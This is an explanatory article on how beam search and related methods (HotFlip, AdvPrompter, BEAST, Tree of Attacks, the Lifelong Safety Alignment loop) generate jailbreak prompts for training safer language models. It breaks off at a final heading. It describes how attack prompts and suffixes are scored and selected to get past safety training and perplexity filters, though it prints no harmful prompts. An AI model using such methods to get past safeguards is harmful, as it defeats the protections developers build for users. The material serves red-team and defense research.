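# Beam search over attack prompts in red-team training loops for language models

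## What is a red-team training loop, and what does beam search do in it?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an outsider does. An attack on a language model is usually a prompt written to draw out an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold. A red-team training loop automates much of this work. One language model writes the attack prompts and another answers them. The developer then retrains both models on the results and repeats the process.

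A red-team training loop needs a way to choose prompts, because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, each trial takes computing time, and most trials fail against a well-trained model. One way is beam search, which tries several prompts, keeps the few that came closest to succeeding, revises those, and repeats. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) traces the method's use in language processing back to the 1970s.

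### Why a safety-trained model still gives harmful answers

Safety training comes late in a model's development, after the model has been trained on a great deal of text. It makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, but it does not delete what the model learned from that text. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these refusals.

*Jailbroken* (2023) offers two explanations of why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict so that the model follows another one at the expense of safety. The second is mismatched generalization. General training covers far more than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered, such as a cipher or a rarely used language. *Generalization Limits of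 Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) explains this mismatch in terms of data, arguing that safety training uses relatively little and tends to overfit to the patterns it contains. On that view, a combination of techniques may work even if the model resists each one separately.

An obvious remedy for mismatched generalization is to find the prompts that safety training missed and add them to the training data. Conflicts between objectives look harder to fix this way, because new examples don't remove the conflict.

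Current systems still have these gaps, but to very different degrees. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find one reusable attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI could not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with anything it tried, and estimated that breaking them would cost more than $14,000. The tests covered whole systems, including the filters around a model, so the good results don't show how much training alone helped. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. It also reports vulnerabilities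 in every system the institute tested.

### Why developers automate the hunt

People are good at inventing attacks, but they are slow and expensive. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes writing varied attack prompts by hand as creative and tedious, and *TriPlay-RL* (2026) presents automation as a replacement for costly manual testing.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes OpenAI's automated red-teaming system, argues that collections of attacks from people, prompted models and real use are too small, so a model trained on them quickly overfits to their patterns and stays vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. A trained attacker can keep producing new prompts aimed at the current version of the defender. OpenAI used about as much computation to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement learning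 stage of its recent production models, and used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red does not use beam search, but it shows that similar loops have moved from research code into production.

Lin and colleagues judge that automated searches explore more systematically than people do but often find a less diverse set of attacks.

### One round of the loop

The loop has three roles. The attacker is the language model that writes the prompts, the defender is the language model that should resist them, and the judge decides whether the defender's answer was safe. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a loop in which the judge can be a fixed rule or a small classifier instead of a language model. Simple rules are fast but crude. For example, a rule that looks for phrases of refusal will mark an answer as safe if it opens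 with an apology and then supplies the harmful content.

Each attack also has a goal, the harmful request that the prompt is meant to get answered. A round then runs as follows:

1. The attacker receives a goal and proposes several candidates, which are possible attack prompts for it.
2. The loop sends each candidate to the defender and records the answer.
3. The judge labels each answer safe or unsafe, or gives it a score.
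4. The developer updates the attacker, so that prompts like the successful ones become more likely.
5. The developer updates the defender, so that it becomes more likely to refuse those prompts.

Proposing, testing and labelling usually repeat many times before either model changes, and the search takes place in that repetition.

Designs differ in when they update the attacker and the defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) alternates, training one while holding the other fixed. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also alternates. Wallace and colleagues instead train the attacker and a population of defenders together. Under either schedule, the defender's training normally also includes harmless requests, because a defender trained only on attacks could score perfectly by refusing everything.

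The simplest way to carry out either update is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects pairs of an input and a desired output, then adjusts the model's weights to make each desired output more probable. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an input x and a desired output made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term is the model's probability for the next correct token, given the input and the correct tokens so far. The attacker trains on pairs where x is a goal and y is a prompt that succeeded on it, while the defender trains on pairs where x is the successful prompt and y is a refusal. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) describes a similar defender update, which fine-tunes the defender on an archive of successful attacks mixed with benign data.

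In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, the model produces its own output, and a reward makes similar outputs more or less likely in future, so no one has to write a correct answer. With either method, the model learns only from the prompts it is trained on.

### Counting successes

The usual measure of progress is the attack success rate. Lin and colleagues give the classical formula as the number of attack queries the model complied with, divided by the number of queries in the test set. Two studies can apply this formula to different things.

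Suppose an attacker writes 8 prompts for each of 100 goals, and 80 of the 800 prompts succeed. The success rate per prompt is 10%. The success rate per goal counts a goal as broken if any of its prompts succeeded. It could be as low as 10%, if all the successes fell on the same ten goals, or as high as 80%, if each fell on a different goal. If every prompt had an independent 10% chance of success, the expected rate per goal would be about 57%.

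The last number comes from a general rule. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which rises quickly with K. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of attempts can distort a comparison. In a published result it examines, one attack method scored 0.89 and another scored 0.31, but the first drew 392 answers from the model for each goal and kept the highest-scoring one, while the second drew only one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

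They also put 160 plain requests, with no attack method, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, and sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that makes the output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, although with a slightly different judge. Some of the 160 requests were not very harmful, so the absolute figures deserve little weight, but the comparison casts doubt on crediting a high success rate to a clever method.

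Both counts are useful for a training loop, because success per goal shows whether a persistent attacker would eventually get the answer, and success per prompt shows how many training examples the loop obtains for the computation it uses. Wang and colleagues report success per goal in their tests of new attacks, with 8 prompts for each goal. Wallace and colleagues also count a test case as broken if at least one attack succeeds.

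### How beam search works

Beam search scores a set of starting candidates and keeps the best k, where k is the beam width. It then makes several new candidates from each one it kept, scores those, and keeps the best k again. It repeats this until it reaches its goal or exhausts its budget. Meister and colleagues describe it as breadth-first search with pruning, because it expands at most k candidates at each level instead of all of them.

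This example shows the benefit of a wider beam. Suppose the judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that come closer to fulfilling the goal. The attacker proposes candidates P, Q and R, and can make two revisions of any candidate the search keeps.

| Candidate | First score | Scores of its two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 0.45 and 0.42 |
| Q | 0.35 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
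| R | 0.20 | never made |

With a width of 1, the search keeps only P, tests its two revisions and ends at 0.45 after five evaluations. This is greedy search, which always follows the single best candidate so far. With a width of 2, the search keeps P and Q, tests their four revisions and ends at 0.70 after seven evaluations. Greedy search misses this result because it drops Q, which scored slightly lower than P at the start but had a much better revision.

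The example slightly favors beam search, because greedy search could have used the two extra evaluations to keep revising its 0.45 candidate, and that might have produced a good result. Each evaluation requires a full answer from the defender and a verdict from the judge, so a fair comparison must give both searches the same number of evaluations.

If R had a revision that scored 0.90, neither search would find it. An exhaustive search would, and in this example it would need only nine evaluations. But if every candidate has two revisions, three candidates become 6, then 12, then 24, while a beam of width 2 tests only four new candidates at each step. Pruning keeps the number of evaluations manageable, but it can discard a low-scoring candidate that would have led to a strong attack.

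A wider beam does not always help. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) give an example in which greedy search finds a sequence with probability 0.18, but a beam of width 2 ends with a less probable one. The wider beam let in candidates that were more probable at the middle step, and they displaced the candidate that led to the better sequence.

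### Searching over tokens and searching over whole prompts

Beam search in language processing usually builds a text one token at a time. In the formal definition given in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020), a candidate is a prefix, the opening part of an unfinished text, and its score is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. At each step the search extends every kept prefix by every token in the vocabulary and keeps the k highest-scoring extensions. A tutorial on machine translation, *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), illustrates this with a vocabulary of three items and k = 2. The search keeps two of the three possible first tokens, extends them to six two-token sequences, and cuts those back to two.

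In a search over whole prompts, every candidate is already complete. The attacker rewrites it, perhaps using the defender's last answer, and the new version may share almost no words with the old one. The score normally comes from outside the attacker, through the defender's answer and the judge, so it can rise or fall from one version to the next. A sum of log-probabilities, by contrast, can never rise as a text grows longer. The example with P, Q and R and the procedure of Wang and colleagues are both searches of this kind.

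Revising prompts based on earlier answers does seem to help. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker model a fixed number of queries to a defender. An attacker that saw the result of each query before writing the next succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. The attacker that saw results followed a single sequence of attempts, so the result supports learning from feedback but is little evidence about whether keeping several candidates at once helps.

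### Why the search matters for training

Pruning has a lasting effect in a training loop, unlike in translation, because both the attacker and the defender are trained on the prompts that survive. If the search drops one kind of prompt in every round, the attacker never receives a successful example of that kind to imitate, and the defender never receives a refusal paired with one. Measuring the success rate with the same search would not reveal this gap. When that rate falls from one round to the next, the defender may have become harder to attack in general, or it may have overfit to the search by learning to resist only the prompts that the search tends to find.

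Wallace and colleagues saw this narrowing in early experiments with a single defender. The attacker often converged on a narrow class of strategies, so they added more defenders with different weaknesses.

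## How does beam search decide which attack prompts to keep?

Beam search needs a score that can rank candidates before any of them has succeeded, and a rule for deciding which ones to keep based on that ranking. Researchers first developed both for attacks on small text classifiers, which were little more than spelling mistakes.

### Spelling mistakes and synonyms

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a neural network that sorted news stories into four topics. Their attack replaced single characters, and it succeeded if the network then chose the wrong topic. Testing every replacement would have meant running the classifier once for each, so they used the gradient, which estimates how much the classifier's loss would rise if the input changed slightly. For replacing character a with character b at some position, the estimate is:

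estimated gain = ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

Here J is the classifier's loss on the correct topic, and x(a) and x(b) are the input values for the two characters at that position. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every replacement at every position. The method requires access to the model's weights (white-box access).

One character replacement is often not enough, so HotFlip uses beam search to combine several. It keeps 10 altered texts at each step and scores each by summing the estimated gains of its replacements, recomputing the gradient after each one. The number of passes through the model grows with the beam width times the number of replacements. Exact scoring would multiply that number by the text length and the alphabet size, or by 14,000 for a 200-character story and 70 symbols.

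Beam search could change up to 10% of a story's characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong topic. Greedy search did worse, especially when the required confidence was high.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then used altered stories for adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against it. Beam search was too slow to produce these stories, so they computed one gradient per story and applied all the best replacements at once. They still tested with beam search, whose success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training on random replacements lowered it only to 95.63%. Training against the faster, weaker search therefore gave partial protection against a stronger one that made the same kind of change. They attribute much of the model's remaining weakness to the difference in strength between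 the two searches.

*White-to-Black* (2019) points out that HotFlip runs a full search for every text and uses nothing from earlier searches. The paper therefore trains a separate attack model on HotFlip's results.

*BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) replaces whole words with synonyms and needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It starts with the most influential words, tries substitutes for each, and scores each candidate by how far it lowers the probability of the correct label. Unlike ordinary beam search, which discards the previous step's candidates after extending them, BeamAttack ranks them alongside the new ones. The search can therefore leave a word unchanged if every substitute would weaken the attack, so its best score never falls.

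The same rule would suit a search over whole prompts, because a rewritten prompt can easily be worse than the original. The drawback is that a strong old candidate can stay in the beam for many steps while the search evaluates revisions that never beat it.

Zhu and colleagues tested several beam widths against BERT, a language model from 2018, on movie reviews:

| Beam width | Attack success rate | Average queries per review |
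|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 101 |
| 2 | 90.6% | 150 |
| 5 | 91.6% | 313 |
| 10 | 92.6% | 516 |

Using five times as many queries improved the result by 3.6 percentage points. Greedy search was already close to the maximum on this task, so we can't tell from the table how much a wider beam would help against a model that resists most attacks.

Adversarial training did little here. Zhu and colleagues added 1,000 attacked reviews to the training data of a smaller network, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.87% to 99.75%. They count the rise in average queries from 563 to 606 as improved robustness, but the attack still almost always succeeded. Adversarial training may have had a larger effect in HotFlip because it generated new attacks throughout training instead of adding one fixed batch, although the tasks and networks also differed.

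### AdvPrompter's score

An attack on a classifier can lower the probability of the correct label, but a language model that writes free text has no correct label. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) instead sets a target answer for the defender in advance, usually a short opening that agrees to the request.

Their attacker writes a suffix, which is text added after the goal. Call the goal x, the suffix q and the desired answer y. The search looks for a suffix that makes this loss small:

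L = A + λF

A = −Σ (1/t) log p_defender(yₜ | x, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

F = −Σ log p_base(qₜ | x, q₁ … qₜ₋₁)

A is the loss on the desired answer. It is low when the defender assigns that answer a high probability given the goal and the suffix. Apart from the factor 1/t, it is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, but here the search changes the prompt while the defender's weights stay fixed.

The factor 1/t gives the first answer token full weight, the second half weight, the third a third, and so on. Paulus and colleagues chose it because the first few tokens strongly influence the rest of the answer. If the defender gives the three tokens of a desired answer probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, then A = 1.61 + 0.35 + 0.07 = 2.03. In the opposite order, the same probabilities would give an A of only 1.11, because the first token would already be likely.

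F is the loss of the suffix under a base language model, one not trained as a chat assistant. It is low when the suffix reads like a natural continuation of the goal, and it keeps the search away from gibberish, which a simple filter can catch.

The weight λ sets how much fluency matters, and Paulus and colleagues used 100 for most defenders. In the formula as written, halving the probability of the suffix then adds about 69 to L, while halving the probability of the first answer token adds 0.69.

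### How AdvPrompter chooses survivors

From here on, w is the beam width, b the branching factor and d the number of search steps, whatever letters the original papers use. AdvPrompter builds the suffix one token at a time, with w = 4, b = 48 and a maximum length of 30 tokens. After the first token, each search step runs as follows:

1. For each of the 4 partial suffixes in the beam, the attacker assigns a probability to every possible next token.
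2. The search draws 48 different tokens from those probabilities and adds each to the partial suffix, which makes 192 candidates in total.
3. The defender and the base model supply the probabilities needed to compute L for every candidate.
4. The search draws 4 candidates at random, with better odds for those with a lower L.

The search returns the suffix with the lowest L in the final beam. The proposals come from the attacker's probabilities, so they improve as the attacker learns from earlier results.

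In the last step, the chance of drawing candidate i first is:

P(i) = exp(−Lᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(−Lⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the draw is. When τ is close to zero, the search almost always keeps the candidates with the lowest loss. When τ is very large, all candidates have nearly the same chance of being kept.

The following step uses invented numbers, with w = 2, b = 3, λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.5. The beam holds two partial suffixes, A and B, and the search has added three tokens to each.

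| Candidate | Answer loss | Suffix loss | L | Chance of being drawn first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.03 | 5.7 | 2.60 | 34% |
| A2 | 2.10 | 6.0 | 2.70 | 28% |
| A3 | 2.90 | 7.0 | 3.60 | 5% |
| B1 | 2.40 | 4.0 | 2.80 | 23% |
| B2 | 2.50 | 8.0 | 3.30 | 8% |
| B3 | 3.40 | 6.0 | 4.00 | 2% |

A strict rule would keep A1 and A2 and drop every candidate that starts with B. If the search instead draws two different candidates at random, at least one from B survives about 65% of the time, but the search has a 37% chance of losing A1, the best candidate.

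That trade-off may be worthwhile. The loss of a half-written suffix only roughly predicts the loss of the finished one, and the gap between A2 and B1 is small. A1 and A2 also differ by only one token, so keeping both gives the search less variety than keeping A1 and B1. Paulus and colleagues report that their random beam search produced much better suffixes than greedy selection did. But that comparison changes both the beam width and the randomness, so it does not establish that a random draw works better than always keeping the top four.

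The step above takes 6 evaluations. With AdvPrompter's settings, the first token takes 48 and each of the other 29 takes 192, or 5,616 per suffix. Each evaluation takes fairly little compute because the defender only assigns probabilities to a short, existing answer.

Paulus and colleagues count 48 candidates per token for their search, against 2,048 for AutoDAN, an earlier gradient-guided search, and call this a 40-fold reduction. Their count covers only one of the beam's four members. Counting all four gives 192 candidates per token, a reduction of about 11-fold.

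### BEAST: a simpler search over tokens

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAST, a similar search without a separate attacker. BEAST also builds a suffix one token at a time, but it draws the possible next tokens from the defender's own probabilities.

BEAST scores a candidate by the perplexity of the desired answer. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and for an answer of n tokens it is:

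perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ))

BEAST's score weights all tokens equally. The three-token answer from before has a perplexity of 2.32 whether its probabilities come in the order 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or the reverse, whereas AdvPrompter's score strongly favors the reverse. BEAST's score also has no fluency term. Instead, BEAST relies on the defender's probabilities to propose readable text.

| | AdvPrompter | BEAST |
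|---|---|---|
| Source of new tokens | The attacker, which changes with training | The defender, which stays fixed |
| Score | Weighted loss on the desired answer, plus a penalty for unnatural text | Perplexity of the desired answer |
| Selection | Random draw that favors low loss | Strictly the lowest scores |
| Access to the defender | Probabilities of the desired answer | Probabilities of the desired answer and of each next suffix token |
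| Evaluations per suffix | 5,616 (w = 4, b = 48, 30 tokens) | 8,775 (w = 15, b = 15, 40 tokens) |

Both searches work without gradients, but they need probabilities that a company may not reveal to outsiders. A developer attacking its own model already has these probabilities.

A trained AdvPrompter attacker can write a new suffix in one or two seconds without any search, whereas BEAST has to search again for every goal. The evaluation counts therefore don't fully compare how much computation the two methods need.

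Sadasivan and colleagues set w and b to the same number. With both at 3, the search succeeded on 66% of prompts against Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and took 10 seconds per prompt. With both at 15, it succeeded on 98%, but took 2.65 minutes per prompt and 25 times as many evaluations. They counted an attack as successful if any of five answers lacked a refusal phrase. That test is generous, but human raters who judged 50 attacks put the success rate at 96%. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had more careful safety training, two minutes of search succeeded only 12% of the time.

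The bigger search also produced less readable suffixes. When Sadasivan and colleagues added a filter that rejected prompts with unusually high perplexity, the success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 98% to 70%. A setting of 7 worked best against the filter.

### Tree of Attacks: searching over whole prompts

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a search designed for defenders that return only text. TAP's candidates are complete prompts, and *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes it as beam search over prompts.

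TAP uses a beam width of 10, a branching factor of 4 and at most 10 search steps. At each step, the attacker writes four revisions of every kept prompt after reading the earlier attempts on that branch, the defender's answers and the scores. Two tests then remove some of the revisions.

In the first test, a judge model checks whether each revised prompt still asks for the same information as the goal, and the search discards those that don't before the defender sees them. The defender answers the remaining prompts, and the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. If any answer is rated 10, the attack has succeeded and the search ends. Otherwise, the second test keeps the ten prompts whose answers were rated highest.

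Since the search starts from a single goal, the beam takes a few steps to fill up. The largest possible number of defender queries in d steps is:

N = b × (min(1, w) + min(b, w) + min(b², w) + … + min(bᵈ⁻¹, w)) ≤ w × b × d

With TAP's settings, the first step makes 4 prompts, the second 16, and each of the other eight 40. The total is 340, slightly below the simple upper limit of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400. TAP usually sends far fewer queries than that, because the search stops at its first success and the first test removes some prompts before they reach the target model. Against two models that are now several generations old, TAP averaged 28.8 queries per goal with a 90% success rate (GPT-4) and 116.2 queries with a 60% success rate (Claude 3 Opus).

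The query count leaves out some of the work. Each revision also requires a call to the attacker and a check for drift, and each answer requires a rating.

Mehrotra and colleagues tried removing parts of the search, with GPT-4 Turbo as the defender and 50 goals:

| Version | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without the test for drift | 72% | 55.4 |
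| Branching factor of 1, repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |

Removing the first test more than doubled the number of queries and lowered the success rate. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that prompts that had drifted from the goal could fill all ten places in the beam and push out the useful ones. A prompt was also up to 50% more likely to be off-goal if the previous prompt was off-goal than if it was on-goal.

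*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) found a similar benefit when training an attacker on branching conversations instead of single prompts. Its search discards turns that go off topic or have the wrong format. With neither test, the attacker succeeded 47% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and 37% against Gemma 2 9B. With only one test, the rates were at least 61% and 58%.

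The row with a branching factor of 1 is harder to interpret. A search that starts from one prompt and makes one revision at a time never has more than one candidate, so it can't use the ratings to choose which prompts to keep. The drop from 84% to 48% therefore reflects the loss of both branching and selection.

### What each score rewards

The three kinds of score favor different prompts, so they would also give a training loop different examples.

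The probability of a compliant opening gives the search the most detailed guidance. Even when the defender refuses two prompts, the score can show that one made that opening a thousand times more likely than the other. But it measures only the opening, and a defender may begin by agreeing and then say nothing harmful. In one case that Paulus and colleagues describe, the suffix had changed the meaning of the request, and the defender gave advice on recognizing and preventing the harm in question.

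A judge's rating covers the whole answer and requires no probabilities, but it is coarser. If the defender refuses every candidate and the judge rates them all 1, TAP's second test chooses among them effectively at random. Ratings may therefore help the search least against the defenders that are hardest to attack.

Scoring prompts for fluency favors those that resemble ordinary writing, which are harder to filter out and closer to what a person might type, but fluency does not itself make a defender comply. In a training loop, a heavy weight on fluency would also leave few garbled attacks for the defender to train on, so it would get little training in refusing them.

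### Spending the search budget

Once the beam is full, each search step requires w × b evaluations, so under a fixed budget, increasing the width, branching factor or depth means reducing at least one of the others. A budget of about 400 evaluations could cover TAP's settings, a width of 2 with a branching factor of 20 and the same depth, or a width of 10 with a branching factor of 20 and only two steps.

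More width can keep a prompt that scores poorly at first, like candidate Q in the earlier example, but it also uses evaluations on weaker candidates. More branching raises the chance of finding a good revision of each surviving prompt, although revisions of the same prompt tend to be similar. More depth gives the search more chances to build on what worked, which helps only if the score is reliable. More depth also takes longer, because a computer can evaluate all the candidates in a step in parallel but has to finish each step before starting the next.

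The published results are more informative about the size of the budget than about how to divide it. In BeamAttack, increasing the width from 1 to 2 added 1.6 points and took about 49 more queries, while increasing it from 7 to 10 added 0.3 points and took 105 more. BEAST gained much more from a bigger search. When Sadasivan and colleagues looked for one suffix that would work on many goals, raising both w and b from 10 to 15 increased the success rate on new goals from 48% to 68% against Vicuna-13B. They changed both settings together, so the result does not show which mattered.

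Strict selection can reduce variety by filling the beam with descendants of one early candidate, and widening the beam only delays this. Running several separate searches may not solve the problem either. Mehrotra and colleagues found that repeated runs of PAIR, the earlier method on which they built TAP, often began with nearly identical strategies. They suspect this happened because the attacker started each run with the same instructions and history.

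A search can also stop too early to be very useful for training. TAP ends when it finds one prompt that works. That is enough for an outside attacker, but it gives a training loop only one successful example for that goal.

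## How does the Lifelong Safety Alignment loop search, and is it beam search?

Lifelong Safety Alignment, the training loop that Wang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, starts with eight prompts per goal and stores every one that succeeds. They call part of their search "beam search", but they describe no step that ranks candidates and drops the weaker ones.

### The attacker and its goals

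The attacker is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Wang and colleagues chose it because it reasons well, follows instructions well, and has had little safety training.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, as the attacker, the loop succeeded on only 8% of the test goals after the first round. With a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size, it succeeded on 52%. Reasoning may explain the gap, since the search asks the attacker to work out why earlier prompts failed. But the two models may also differ in how readily they write attacks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

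The goals are 4,000 illegal instructions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with another 100 set aside for testing. The published examples range in severity from illegal film streaming to drug production, and the loop counts a success on either the same way.

### Two hardened models

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, made the starting defender, RR, from Llama 3 8B. The initials stand for representation rerouting. A representation is the set of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Zou and colleagues argue that refusal training leaves the representations behind harmful answers intact, so a prompt that gets past the refusal can still reach them. They therefore changed those representations directly, using two losses:

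rerouting loss = max(0, cos(r_old, r_new)), on harmful text

retain loss = ‖r_old − r_new‖, on harmless text and refusals

Here r_old is the original model's representation of a text and r_new is the retrained model's. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss pushes the new representation of harmful text away from the old one until the two are at right angles, and the second keeps the representations of other text as they were. When RR starts to produce a harmful answer, its output should break down into a refusal or incoherent text.

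Zou and colleagues ran ten tests, one with plain requests and nine with attacks, and the average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the harmful answer and leaves the model to continue, had one of the biggest drops, from 84.9% to 3.3%.

Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later broke the model 100% of the time by altering the numbers that represent the input tokens. An attacker limited to text can't do this, so the result doesn't predict how RR will perform in a training loop, but it suggests that the original tests underestimated what a stronger attack could achieve.

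Wang and colleagues use a second hardened model, LAT, only to test whether attacks developed against RR also work elsewhere. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, trained it with attacks on its internal activations instead of its prompts. Each training step has two parts:

1. Find a small change δ to the activations that makes a harmful answer more likely.
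2. With δ in place, update the model's weights to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.

Sheshadri and colleagues applied these changes at four layers of the model and limited their size. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of prefilling fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, and PAIR's fell from 8.9% to 3.3%.

LAT is much less useful than RR in ordinary work. On a set of general tests, Wang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 47.2% for LAT and 56.2% for RR, with most of the gap coming from one coding test and one instruction-following test. Both models descend from Llama 3 8B, so an attack that transfers from RR to LAT may not transfer to an unrelated model.

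Neither model is the current state of the art. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) use both as baselines and report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods achieved. They argue that existing adversarial training covers too little of natural language, which leaves models vulnerable to simple changes such as translating a request or putting it in the past tense.

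Before any training in the loop, Wang and colleagues' attacker broke 55% of the test goals against RR and 39% against LAT. The 55% is not directly comparable with Zou and colleagues' average of 3.8%, because the goals, attacks and judges differ, and Wang and colleagues allowed eight prompts per goal. If each of the eight prompts had an independent 9.5% chance of success, together they would break about 55% of goals.

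### The warm start

The attacker begins with strategies from published research. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o ten papers on jailbreaks, and their code where available. The papers cover methods such as ciphers, persuasion, role-play and hiding a request in computer code. GPT-4o summarized each paper, including the general strategy, steps for applying it and an example. Wang and colleagues discarded the cases in which GPT-4o refused.

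The attacker then applied these strategies to goals, RR answered the resulting prompts, and the judge labelled the answers. Each attempt produced a record of the strategy, prompt, answer and goal. Successful attempts went into the success buffer and failed ones into the failure buffer. Wang and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made or whether they tried every strategy on every goal.

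At least one of the ten papers gave the attacker a strong attack to start from. This attack, which hides requests in code, already succeeded 68.5% of the time against RR and 29% against LAT. The other published attacks that Wang and colleagues tested from this set succeeded against RR at most 4% of the time.

### The search, step by step

During the search, the defender stays fixed. The first search step runs as follows:

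1. The attacker reads a record of failed attempts at a goal and analyzes why they failed.
2. It revises the failed strategy or invents a new one, and writes a prompt that applies it. It does this eight times, which produces eight pairs of a strategy and a prompt.
3. The defender answers each of the eight prompts.
4. The judge, which combines two models, labels each answer safe or unsafe.
5. Successful attempts go into the success buffer. The loop appends each failed attempt to the earlier record and returns the longer record to the failure buffer.

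With 4,000 goals, the first step produces 4,000 × 8 = 32,000 attack prompts. The defender must answer each prompt, and the judge must evaluate each answer. If the attacker does as well on these goals as on the test goals, at least one prompt will succeed for about 2,200 of them. The success buffer would then gain at least that many examples in one step, and probably more, because several prompts can succeed on the same goal.

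To save computation, Wang and colleagues repeat the process in later steps with one new attempt instead of eight. The search ends after five steps, or earlier if the attacker has broken 95% of the goals. About halfway through, the loop retrains the attacker on the success buffer, so a better attacker may write the later revisions. After the search, the loop updates the attacker again and then the defender, which completes one of the experiment's two rounds.

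The 95% limit probably had no effect in the second round. By then the defender had trained on the first round's attacks, and the attacker broke only 4% of the test goals with eight prompts each. Four more steps, with one revision at a time, would be unlikely to raise that to 95%.

In the paper, N stands for both the number of samples (8, then 1) and the maximum number of search steps (5).

### One goal through three search steps

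In this example, the warm start has produced one failed prompt, P0, for an invented goal, G. In the first step, the attacker writes P1 to P8, and all eight fail. The example assumes that each failure then starts a separate record with its own revisions. The letters a and b mark a prompt's first and second revisions, so P4b is the second revision of P4.

| After | Success buffer | Failure buffer |
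|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Empty | P0 |
| Search step 1 | Empty | Eight records: P0 + P1, P0 + P2, and so on to P0 + P8 |
| Search step 2 | Empty | Eight records: P0 + P1 + P1a, and so on to P0 + P8 + P8a |
| Search step 3 | P4b | Seven records that now also include a failed second revision, and P0 + P4 + P4a |

Each prompt in the table stands for a full attempt, including the strategy and the defender's answer. The success buffer receives P4b without the failures that led to it. The three steps use 24 prompts.

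Wang and colleagues don't state clearly whether the eight branches continue separately like this. "One new attempt" could instead mean one for the whole goal. In that case, the attacker would read a single record of all the failures so far and write one revision, and the three steps would use 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 prompts. Over five steps and 4,000 goals, the two readings give these upper limits:

| Reading | Prompts per goal | Prompts in total |
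|---|---|---|
| One revision for each failed branch | 8 + 4 × 8 = 40 | 160,000 |
| One revision for each goal | 8 + 4 × 1 = 12 | 48,000 |

Two details favor separate branches, though neither rules out the other reading. The formula for the growing record adds one failed attempt at a time to the earlier record, not all eight together. A sample of the attacker's input shows one earlier attempt in full and the names of three other strategies that had failed.

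The difference also affects how varied the attacks are. When the branches are separate, the attacker has no access to what failed in the other seven, so it may repeat the same idea several times. Keeping one record per goal lets it avoid all the earlier failures, but gives it only one chance per step to find something better.

The paper also leaves unclear whether the search continues on a goal after one of its prompts succeeds, and whether "half" of five steps puts the attacker's first update after the second step or the third. Wang and colleagues have released code that may settle these points.

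### Is this beam search?

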